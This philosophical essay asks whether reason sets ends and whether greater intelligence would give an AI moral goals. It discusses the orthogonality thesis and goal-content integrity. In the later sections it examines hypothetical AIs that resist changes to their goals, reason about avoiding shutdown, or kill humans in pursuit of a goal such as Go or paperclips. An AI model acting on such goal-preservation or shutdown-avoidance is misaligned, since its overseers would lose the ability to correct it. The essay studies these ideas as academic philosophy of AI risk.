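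Korsgaard contrasts this search with a more modest use of reason, in which we ask only whether an end gets in the way of other good things. Suppose a man enjoys imagining his neighbour's misfortunes. By the modest test, his pleasure is wrong only if it causes harm or displaces something better. Korsgaard's rationalist wants a sufficient reason for the pleasure itself, and doesn't accept the man's enjoyment as one.

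### Whether taking the means presupposes a standard for ends

Many people who doubt that reason sets ends still think it irrational to will an end and refuse to take the necessary means. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that they can't accept this requirement by itself. Her argument, pieced together with her later lecture, goes roughly as follows:

1. To will an end is to set yourself to bring it about, which is more than wanting it.
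2. Nothing counts as a requirement unless people can break it.
3. If a person's end is just whatever she is in fact moved to pursue, she can't break the requirement to take the means. When she stops pursuing the means, she no longer has the end.
4. So her end must have some authority over her even when she isn't moved by it. She must treat the fact that she wills it as a reason to pursue it.
5. So reason can require people to take the means to their ends only if it also requires them to have certain ends.

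The first step is fairly uncontroversial. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that nobody has to take the means to something they merely happen to desire. Korsgaard supports the second and third steps by separating mistakes from irrationality. A woman who puts vermouth and olives in a glass of vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has made a mistake, but there is nothing wrong with her will. If every failure to take the means were like this, "you ought to see a dentist" would only predict that you would go if you understood what the visit would do for you, just as we say that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. People do reliably take the means to their ends, but that doesn't show that reason requires it, since nobody would think reason required people to cry and stamp their feet when criticized, even if they did so just as reliably.

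Korsgaard then argues that an end gets its authority from the agent's autonomy, the capacity to give laws to oneself, which she thinks is also the source of moral requirements. If she is right, anyone who plans a robbery has already accepted the source of the moral requirement not to commit it.

Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, defends Hume by denying that there is any requirement to take the means. He argues that such a requirement would have to be obviously reasonable and also possible to break, and that no version of it is both. A command to do whatever your desires need is not reasonable. If a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and could get one only by stealing it, reason doesn't tell him to steal, because he can give up the idea of the ring. But people can't always be expected to give up what they want, either. Someone who believes that only the slaughter of half of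 humanity would bring world peace can despair of peace without ceasing to value it. Finlay therefore restricts the requirement to what people *intend*:

If you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, you ought either to intend M or to stop intending E.

Finlay accepts that this requirement is reasonable, but thinks nobody could break it. If I intend to spot the kitten in the dark, and believe I must turn on the light to do so, then I already intend to turn on the light. A smoker who has resolved to give up and then lights a cigarette seems to be a counterexample. Finlay replies that the smoker hasn't broken the requirement if he can still give up tomorrow. If he had resolved never to smoke again from that moment, he has abandoned the resolution, perhaps while hiding this from himself.

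Korsgaard gives a similar example of a woman determined to get over her fear of roller coasters, who walks away in terror when the moment comes. Finlay thinks she no longer intends to ride. For Korsgaard, willing an end involves a commitment that lasts beyond the present moment. Someone who let fear or boredom derail her every time would never will anything, and there would be no agent apart from her passing impulses. Finlay answers that past resolutions don't always bind us. If he had resolved as a child never to make his children eat vegetables, he would not be irrational to make his daughter eat hers.

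The vegetables are a poor comparison for the smoker, who made his resolution because he expected to be tempted. Finlay's argument also applies only to means the agent believes are necessary. He admits in a note that it may be irrational to choose a worse means over a better one for no reason, and people seem able to do this. His case against the requirement is therefore incomplete.

Hume's followers have an easier reply. They can accept the requirement and reject Korsgaard's fifth step. Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, discusses G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has resolved to kill someone. In Finlay's formulation, he can comply with the requirement by buying a gun or by giving up the murder. The requirement is only that his intentions be consistent, and it is hard to see why that should depend on some ends being required. Korsgaard could answer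 that we care about consistency among our beliefs because we want them to be true, and that consistent intentions would be pointless if no end were better than any other. That is a fair challenge, but the Mafioso's other concerns could provide a standard for judging his ends, and that standard need not be moral.

Kong objects to Korsgaard on Kantian grounds. In Kong's reading of Kant, hypothetical imperatives depend on knowing what causes what and on choosing effective means, not on the moral law. So Kant can say that a murder may be well planned and still forbidden.

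The requirement to take the means to one's ends supports self-interest no more than morality. Many economists and some philosophers assume that a purely instrumental reasoner will try to satisfy as many of his desires as possible. Korsgaard points out that the requirement doesn't commit anyone to this goal, or to preferring it to one strong desire. Kant's example is a man with gout who eats what he likes today and puts up with the pain later. If he is making a mistake, some further principle about ends has to explain why.

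### Making a vague end more definite

The dissertation *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991) explains why many people think all practical reasoning is about means. It is hard to imagine what, other than a goal or desire the person already has, could support a conclusion about what to do. David Wiggins's holidaymaker suggests an answer, since she had to decide what would count as an interesting holiday before she could plan one.

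Henry Richardson developed this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Specifying an end means replacing it with a narrower one, so that whatever achieves the narrower end also achieves the original. Ana, who wants to be a good daughter, might decide that this means keeping her father company during his illness as well as paying for his treatment. She also wants to be a good mother, and the two ends conflict as long as she thinks each requires all her evenings. She can look for specifications of both that are compatible and that she can still accept as what she cared about. She has a reason to choose the ones that better fit her other commitments.

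In her lecture on egoism, Korsgaard argues that when we deliberate, we are trying to determine what we ought to want, so our conclusions are not just reminders of what we already want deep down. A critic might say that Ana is only finding out what she wanted all along, but she may have had no view about evenings until she had to form one.

Specification shows that reasoning about ends is more than a search for causes, but it doesn't refute Hume's claim about motivation. Ana cares about sitting with her father because she already cared about being a good daughter. Specification doesn't favour moral ends either. A man who wants to "get even" can consider as carefully as Ana does whether that means a beating or a public humiliation, and choose the one that best suits the rest of his life.

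### Pain on future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He knows that the pain on Tuesday will be worse, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is just a name on the calendar. Hume could not have traced this preference to a false belief, yet Parfit thought it plainly irrational, because the fact that one pain is worse than another is a reason to avoid it and the day of the week is not.

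Sharon Street replied in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that we should imagine the man in more detail. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one version, in which his preferences change at midnight. Suppose the pain on Tuesday would be 100 and the pain on Wednesday 1. On Monday he counts them as 0 and 1, so he books the operation for Tuesday. When Tuesday comes he counts them as 100 and 1, and would do almost anything to escape, so on Monday he may have to take steps to stop himself from backing out. We can criticize him without assuming that it is irrational to ignore Tuesdays, because his choice on Monday was a bad one by the standard of his own preferences on Tuesday.

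In Street's other version, the man doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays either. He lies on the operating table and feels the knife, but it bothers him no more than the prospect of it did. Such a man would be very strange, but Street thinks he makes no mistake, because his values are consistent and he has missed no facts. She suggests that he seems irrational because we picture someone like ourselves, who would certainly care once the operation began.

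This man may not be in agony at all, since Parfit hardly had in mind a sensation that doesn't bother the person who has it. The blog post proposes a third reading. A harder case for Street would be a man who suffers on Tuesdays exactly as we would and hates every minute of it, but who never thinks, on that day or any other, that this is a reason to avoid it. His attitudes don't change when Tuesday begins, and his suffering is real. It is hard to believe that he is making no mistake, though it is also hard to say what anyone could tell him that would make him see it.

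Even if Parfit is right about the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, the example concerns only the man's attitude to his own pain. Parfit also described someone who cares about other people's suffering only if they are within a mile of him, which is just as arbitrary. But an egoist cares about nobody else at any distance. He relies only on the distinction between himself and other people, which Sidgwick thought was real and fundamental. To show that the egoist's ends are contrary to reason, Parfit needs the stronger claim that anyone's agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it. He believed this too, but the Tuesday example doesn't prove it.

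### What better reasoning would change

Suppose that the Mafioso wants to kill a rival to avenge his brother, and that he gets better at reasoning every year.

| View | What happens to his plan for revenge | Ends that better reasoning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | He drops it if he learns that the rival is innocent, or if his feelings change. Otherwise he plans it better. | None in particular |
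| Wiggins and Richardson | He works out what revenge means to him, and drops it if it fits badly with his other ends. | Coherent ones |
| Street | He keeps it if it fits everything else he values. | Coherent ones |
| Parfit | He sees that the rival's suffering is a reason against it. | Ends supported by reasons, which Parfit thought include moral ones |
| Kant and Korsgaard | He sees that he couldn't will everyone to kill for revenge. | Moral ones |

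Hume's view allows desires to change more than the word "slave" suggests. He says that a man who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent will stop wanting it as soon as someone convinces him he is mistaken. If the Mafioso learns that his rival has three small children, his kindness to children may outweigh his resentment. But he must already have that kindness, since a man without it might use the children to find their father.

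What coherence requires also depends on the values a person starts with. If the Mafioso values mercy and his good name in the town, he may have to give up the murder to be consistent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has no gentler values that conflict with his cruelty, and Street accepts that his reasons would depend on the values he has. Making his ends more coherent would only remove distractions from his cruelty.

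Parfit and Kant think good reasoning shows that the Mafioso *should* drop his plan, but it doesn't follow that he will. If Parfit is right about which ends are irrational and Hume is right about motivation, a perfect reasoner could know that his end was contrary to reason and keep it. Korsgaard would deny that he reasoned perfectly. She compares the principles of reason to the rules of English grammar, which describe how people construct sentences insofar as they are speaking English. On her view, people reason well about what to do only to the extent that they act on their conclusions, so a man who recognized a decisive reason against murder and committed it anyway would have reasoned badly. But he could still be superb at prediction, planning and finding means, which is all that Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires.

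## Whether greater intelligence would bring moral goals

Socrates thought that nobody does wrong knowingly. In Plato's *Protagoras* he rejects the common view that anger, fear or pleasure can drag knowledge about like a slave. For the sake of argument, he treats pleasure as what is good. Suppose a man knows that drinking tonight will give him 5 units of pleasure and deprive him of 8 tomorrow, and he drinks anyway. He has given up more of what he wants for less of it, so Socrates concludes that he must have miscalculated. Tonight's pleasure looks bigger because it is near, as nearby objects do, and an art of measurement would correct the error.

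This makes the man imprudent, but not immoral. To reach wrongdoing, Socrates needs a further claim, which he defends in the *Gorgias*:

- Everyone wants what is good for himself.
- Doing wrong is always bad for the person who does it.
- So anyone who does wrong is mistaken about how to get what he wants.

Aristotle objected that people plainly act against what they know to be best. It is also hard to believe that crime was bad for a thief who died rich and contented. But even if Socrates' argument works, it doesn't show that intelligence changes anyone's terminal goals. On his account, the thief and the honest man both want their own good, and the thief has chosen a poor means to it. Hume could agree that better reasoning would correct the thief. Socrates gives us no reason to expect good behaviour from an agent that doesn't want its own good, or has no good of its own.

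### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom holds that an agent could have more or less any combination of intelligence and final goals, a claim known as the *orthogonality thesis*. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at working out means to ends, and thinks this skill can serve any goal. A machine could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

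Bostrom thinks people find such a machine hard to believe in because they generalize from human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to impress people who want the agent to be less efficient. None of these exceptions has anything to do with morality.

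Hume's view of motivation would support the thesis. If beliefs never motivate anyone by themselves, an agent could learn every moral truth without gaining a new goal. But Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume, and he describes three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

- The agent might have other desires that are strong enough to override them.
- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.
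- It might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and still be very good at finding ways to reach a goal.

He adds that if grasping moral truths takes some faculty besides intelligence, an agent could lack that faculty and still plan superbly. Leaving more abilities out of "intelligence" makes the thesis easier to defend, but we then learn less from it about agents that also have those abilities.

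### Possible agents, likely agents and the effect of intelligence

Three claims are easy to confuse: that highly intelligent agents without moral goals are possible, that they are likely, and that intelligence does not make an agent any more likely to have moral goals. Some invented figures show how these claims differ. Suppose we could survey all the intelligent systems that people will ever build and count how many have moral goals.

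| Share with moral goals, less intelligent systems | Share with moral goals, more intelligent systems | Would a very intelligent system probably lack moral goals? | Does intelligence push towards them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Yes | No |
| 10% | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 99% | No | Yes |
| 99% | 99% | No | No |

Intelligent systems without moral goals are possible in every row. In the last row nearly all systems are moral, but only because their builders took care to make them so.

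Yudkowsky has stated a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, and both appear in the blog post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*. The weak form claims only that an agent good at making paperclips is possible, because making paperclips is a problem an agent can solve. The strong form adds that it is no harder for an intelligent agent to exist with one goal than with another, which comes close to denying that intelligence pushes agents toward particular goals.

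Armstrong mainly argues that intelligent agents with a given goal are possible. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner that maximizes whatever reward it receives. No real computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine asking it to design an agent that *could* exist and would pursue the same goal. If AIXI would succeed, such an agent is possible. Anyone who denies this for a goal G must claim that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce an intelligent agent that pursues G. They must also claim that a human society with huge resources would fail to build one in a million years, and could not even pursue G itself. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

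It would be very strange to say these things about paperclips. John Danaher, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 9*, also finds the paperclip maximizer logically consistent at first glance, because we seem able to imagine one. But we can't learn much from either argument about what is likely. For example, a society with a million years to work on it could build an excellent chess program that resigned whenever it was about to win, but nobody expects to come across one.

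Armstrong's fallback position is that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. He presents this as weaker than the claim that we could build intelligent agents with more or less any goal, but in one respect it is more ambitious. A single intelligent agent with a strange goal would prove that such agents are possible, but it wouldn't prove that intelligence hardly constrains goals.

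### From moral truths to moral goals

The opposing argument in *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* is about likelihood, and the post concedes that it leaves Yudkowsky's weak form untouched. It goes roughly like this:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs.
3. So they tend to have more true *moral* beliefs.
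4. Believing that something is wrong gives an agent a good reason, and a motive, not to do it.
5. So very intelligent agents will probably have goals that fit the moral truth.

Even if greater intelligence brings truer beliefs in general, it may not bring truer moral beliefs. An engineer with false beliefs about steel finds out when her bridge falls down, but an agent with false moral beliefs need not fail at anything it is trying to do. A defender of the argument could reply that intelligent people discover truths in pure mathematics without this kind of practical test. But mathematicians catch many errors because they lead to contradictions, and a thoroughly cruel set of values can be consistent. The argument therefore works only if there are moral truths that an agent could discover by reasoning from almost any starting point.

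Commenters on the post found further gaps. One noted that believing in an objectively privileged system that condemns an act is different from believing that the act is wrong, and that even the second belief is different from not doing it. Another objected that the premises describe tendencies, from which nobody can infer that the result is likely. Suppose that moral realism is true and that a superintelligent agent has an 80% chance of discovering the moral truth. If it does, it has a 70% chance of caring. If it cares, there is a 50% chance that this outweighs its other goals. The chance that it ends up moral is

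0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28.

If a less intelligent agent would have had a 5% chance of being moral, intelligence has made morality considerably more likely, but the superintelligent agent is still probably not moral. The post acknowledges in a footnote that other motives could outweigh the moral one.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) sets out what would have to be true for a superintelligent agent to be forced to be moral. An objectively true morality would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn what it is, and any such agent that knew it would have to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The last condition is much stronger than motivational internalism, the view that judging an act to be one's duty necessarily brings *some* motivation to do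 it.

In one of Häggström's examples, a machine's only goal is to win at Go. It could easily work out that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments than sparing them, but it probably wouldn't care, because breaking the Commandments has no bearing on its goal. If the Commandments were the true morality and the Tall Order held, the machine would spare us. Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his own reasoning.

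He also describes a middle position, which Armstrong suggested to him. We can think of an agent's final goal as moving through a space of possible goals while the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it always comes to rest at the point morality prescribes. On the middle position, there might be a few resting places, and the one the agent reached would depend on where it started. Reflection would then rule out most bizarre goals without guaranteeing a moral one.

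Even a moral superintelligence might not be good for us. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality. A machine that followed it would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, because our brains are far from the best arrangement for that. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested letting the machine have almost all of the accessible universe while we keep the Milky Way.

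### Understanding morality and caring about it

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that the orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as independent of final goals, but not of moral understanding. A superintelligent machine might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and might write the best papers in ethics. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, this understanding gives it no reason to stop.

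An internalist will object that someone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on motivation, with about 41% for internalism and 45% for externalism, the view that a person can make a moral judgement and remain unmoved. The argument needs both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

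Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Dung is willing to grant the strongest version because he thinks it still doesn't help. He says internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral judgements will cause.

He explains this with the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory perfectly well and doesn't care. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but they deny that he really judges that he ought to help people when he says so. Perhaps he uses "ought" only to mean what other people call obligatory. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the strong internalist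 concludes that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

If nobody can judge killing wrong without some motivation not to kill, it doesn't follow that reasoning about killing will produce that motivation. Similarly, nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining, but studying meteorology doesn't make it rain.

The internalist can still object that the uncaring machine isn't superintelligent. On this view, a machine that makes no genuine moral judgements doesn't know the moral truth, and a superintelligent agent should understand everything important. The objection fails on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, because the machine can predict and plan without moral knowledge. On a richer definition the machine isn't fully intelligent, but that definition makes concern for morality part of what "intelligence" means. We still don't know whether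 machines that excel at science and strategy will care about morality.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think that a similar ambiguity spoils the best-known argument that AI threatens human survival. They set it out as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

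They accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" in two ways. A machine would need *general* intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, to escape human control. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

To explain the difference, Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. Likewise, an adult playing chess with a small child can consider what the game is for and let the child win. Müller and Cannon then imagine a superintelligent Go-playing program. According to those who fear it, the program can realize that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that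 killing all humans would improve its chances, but it can't realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to say that the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

Häggström answers that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent program can consider any thought we can, including that the moon is made of green cheese, but it won't believe that one, because it is intelligent and the thought is false. It can also consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "utility" means the number of Go games the program wins, killing everyone while winning just as many games has a utility of exactly zero. The program therefore rejects the thought as false, and this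 doesn't require any gap in its intelligence.

This answer removes the charge of arbitrariness only if evaluative words refer to the program's own goal. Müller and Cannon would say that they don't, and that the program ought to see that killing people is bad whatever its goal is. Häggström recognizes this, which is why he goes on to discuss moral realism. The dispute about the meaning of "intelligence" therefore leads back to the earlier dispute about whether there are moral truths that would motivate any intelligent agent that found them.

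Müller and Cannon also argue from experience that people do reflect on their goals, and that someone brought up to care only about counting sand could come to see that this was a waste of a life. That seems right, but such a person would also get lonely, hungry and bored, and would have seen other people enjoying themselves. She could judge the counting against everything else she cares about. A machine that cared about nothing except sand would have no other standard to apply, however long it reflected.

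Choosing a definition of intelligence does not settle whether greater intelligence would bring moral goals. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning that calling behaviour intelligent both describes and evaluates it. That may be why it sounds odd to call the paperclip maximizer intelligent. Heylighen recounts a similar example from Yudkowsky, in which a machine that is supposed to make people happy measures happiness by counting smiles and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Critics replied that this would hardly be a sign of intelligence. It would be a stupid way to make people happy, but if the machine's terminal goal is to increase the number of smiles, it has made no mistake about means, and calling it stupid would not make it less effective.

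### Whether learning brings values with it

A more promising objection concerns how an agent becomes intelligent. Dung quotes a 2020 paper in which Peter Railton suggests that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If the capacities to respond to evidence and to morally relevant facts develop together, then sensitivity to those facts could be "a deep feature" of highly intelligent systems, one that engineers could not easily remove without damaging the rest of the system.

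Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligent agent *must* be moral, so his suggestion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it bears on whether immoral ones are likely. Dung again answers by distinguishing moral ability from moral motivation. He is clearly right in part, since a confidence trickster has to notice what his victims fear and whom they trust, and uses this against them. But Railton might mean that agents learn to notice such things *by* caring about other people, as children seem to learn what hurts others partly by being upset when they cry. If that were the only way to learn, Dung's distinction would not be enough to answer him.

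Dung in effect accepts this. He says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals in order to have, or to learn, certain abilities. He thinks current AI is evidence against such a link. In reinforcement learning, designers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward that isn't too rare. Some game-playing programs have become very competent at pursuing a pointless goal, moving in circles forever because this happened to score points.

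However, video games are narrow. Dung leaves open whether designers could use just any reward to train a system that solves a wide range of complicated real-world problems. He also notes that it is harder to say what final goal a system trained in some other way would have.

Heylighen bases his objection on evolution. Living things must maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has given them internal criteria that guide them towards survival. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. He argues that values are such criteria, and that they make intelligence possible by ruling out most of what an agent might otherwise have to consider. Without them, the agent would face what AI researchers call the *frame problem*, the problem of working out what is relevant. If a situation has 300 features that can each be present or absent, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations,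 or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could assign a utility to each combination.

Heylighen thinks the language models behind today's chatbots avoid this problem because they learn from human writing and absorb human values along with knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

Heylighen's argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone could build a machine that calculates how many paperclips every possible action would produce. But a machine built to maximize paperclips could manage with rough estimates. Chess programs can't examine every possible game either, and they beat the best human players with winning as their only goal. Heylighen could reply that the world, unlike a chessboard, has no fixed list of features, so an agent acting in it needs a much richer sense of what matters.

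Even so, a sense of what matters need not be a moral one. An experienced burglar walking down a street immediately notices the open window, the alarm and the uncollected post. His values make him efficient, but they are wrong. The berry-eating animal's criteria help it survive, and a predator's help it kill. Language models learn from human writing, which contains cruelty as well as kindness. Heylighen himself says that the real challenge is to ensure that these models apply the ethical values they have learned. There would be no need to ensure this if absorbing the values were enough.

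### Why an agent might keep its goals

An intelligent agent may not improve its terminal goals even if it can reflect on them. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. He calls this *goal-content integrity*. It applies only to terminal goals, since a sensible agent will change its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant.

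Häggström describes a paperclip maximizer that considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and until it changes its goal, its only standard is the number of paperclips. Suppose it can make 1,000 a year for the next ten years if it keeps its goal and none if it switches. It compares 10,000 paperclips with zero and keeps its goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that if the machine switched goals for that reason, its original goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal", rather than simply to make paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal that survives reflection.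 Anyone who thinks that moral truth moves every intelligent agent will deny this assumption.

Bostrom himself allows exceptions. An agent might have a final goal about its goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might drop part of a complicated goal because storing it takes too many resources, or adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will deal with it. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine orders the paperclip maximizer to start caring about ecosystems. The machine threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find if the maximizer refuses, and offers to make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if it obeys. The paperclip maximizer obeys, because that leads to more paperclips.

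People change their goals for weaker reasons. Bostrom suggests that this is often because they don't know exactly what their final goals are. Häggström goes further and sees this flexibility as a symptom of confusion. For him, the closest human approximation to a machine's single-mindedness is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. Dung compares it to the desire to eat and breathe, which people don't reason themselves out of. But these comparisons only show that some human motives resist reflection. People have also given up beliefs about honour and revenge that were once central to their lives, and it would be strange to call all of them confused.

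Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to examine the claim more formally. He found that even if we pick an agent's desires at random, instrumental rationality biases the agent towards choices that preserve those desires. The agent may still choose otherwise, depending on what else is at stake.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it can't be failing to take suitable means to it.

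A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants to paint the wall, so she leaves it half finished. According to Southan and colleagues, she was never instrumentally irrational, because she worked on the goal while she had it and couldn't neglect it once it was gone.

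The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that keeping the goal was necessary for that. The paper anticipates this objection. It answers that an agent normally mustn't deprive itself of the means it will need, but that this doesn't hold when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when the failure occurs. The critic disagrees, because she thinks people are instrumentally irrational if they don't take the necessary means, whether or not they later have a goal that goes unfulfilled.

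Under Finlay's version of the requirement, people can comply either by taking the means or by giving up the end. If Marian had decided on the first day that she didn't care about the wall, she would have complied, and nobody could accuse her of incoherence. But in the example she still intends to have a blue wall when she leaves the button alone. She has done neither, so the critic seems to be right about her. Southan and colleagues have a stronger case with an agent that drops its goal outright.

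What an agent does depends on how it evaluates the future. Another commenter distinguishes an agent that judges every future moment by its present goal from one that judges each moment by the goal it will have then. Suppose pressing the button leads to a blue wall, worth 10 by Marian's present goal, and not pressing it leads to a half-painted wall, worth 0. If she judges by her present goal, she presses the button. If she judges by whatever goal she will have tomorrow, she should look for a goal that is very easy to satisfy, such as wanting the wall to stay as it is. Most people who worry about goal-content integrity have the first kind of agent in mind, and that kind of agent keeps its goal whether or not rationality strictly requires it to.

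In the same discussion, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that a superintelligent agent might keep its goals for other reasons. He claims only that abandoning them need not be irrational. On this view, a very intelligent agent could give up a bad goal, but would have no reason to replace it with a better one. An agent that started out with the goals of being honest and kind could also abandon them without being instrumentally irrational.

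## Moral conduct as a means to other goals

An agent with no moral goals might still behave morally because doing so helps it achieve its other goals. A paperclip maximizer that buys steel has a reason to pay its suppliers, since they will stop delivering if it doesn't. If every kind of moral conduct helped an agent in this way, it would matter much less whether intelligence brings moral goals.

### Glaucon's three kinds of good

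In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon divides goods into three kinds. We want harmless pleasures only for their own sake. We want knowledge, sight and health both for themselves and for their results. Exercise, medical treatment and earning a living are disagreeable, and we choose them only for what they bring. Socrates puts justice in the second group, which he thinks is the best. Glaucon replies that most people put it in the third, as a nuisance they bear for rewards and a good reputation. He doesn't share their opinion, but he defends it as well as he can because he wants to hear Socrates refute it.

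According to this popular view, justice began as a bargain. It is best to wrong other people and go unpunished, and worst to suffer wrongs without being able to retaliate. People who can't do the first without risking the second agree not to wrong one another. Anyone strong enough to do without the bargain would be mad to accept it.

Glaucon then tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would behave exactly like an unjust one, which would prove that nobody is just willingly.

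The ring of Gyges works like asking whether you would still want something if it led to nothing further. It removes punishment and disgrace to show whether any wish to be just remains. But the result is harder to interpret than Glaucon suggests. Terminal goals can be outweighed, so Gyges may have cared about justice but wanted a kingdom more. If he also stole things he hardly wanted, that would be stronger evidence that he didn't care about justice.

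Glaucon also compares a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be wicked with a wicked man whom everyone believes to be just. The just man is tortured on the rack, while the wicked man grows rich. His brother Adeimantus adds that parents and poets praise justice only for its rewards, so a clever young man will conclude that he needs only a reputation for justice. Socrates spends much of the rest of the dialogue arguing that justice is a kind of health of the soul. Even if he is right, this gives an agent no reason to be just unless the agent cares about the state of its own soul.

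### Hobbes's Foole and Hume's knave

Thomas Hobbes considered a similar challenge in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). A "Foole" says that everyone has to look after himself, so it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. He thinks this is clearest when breaking an agreement would win him a throne, because a king need not fear what others can do to him.

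Hobbes replies that we should judge an act by what the agent could expect, so a lucky result doesn't make a reckless act wise. Where there is no government, nobody can survive without allies. Someone who declares it reasonable to cheat his allies can stay among them only if they misjudge him, and he can't count on that. Hobbes thinks rebellion is unreasonable too, because it will probably fail, and if it succeeds it teaches others to rebel against the new ruler.

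Hobbes's reply is strong against a fool who announces his opinions, but a fool who keeps them to himself can estimate how likely his allies are to find out. Suppose belonging to the group is worth 100 to him and cheating would gain him 10. If the group would expel him on discovery, he gains on average by cheating whenever the risk of discovery is below 10%. Hobbes gives good reasons to think the risk is often higher, but no reason to think it always is.

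Hume described a more careful cheat, the "sensible knave", near the end of his second *Enquiry*. The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and follows it as a general rule, but he cheats when he can enrich himself without doing much damage to society. Hume thought this problem arises only for justice, which for him mainly concerns property and promises, because kindness and good manners make a person happier.

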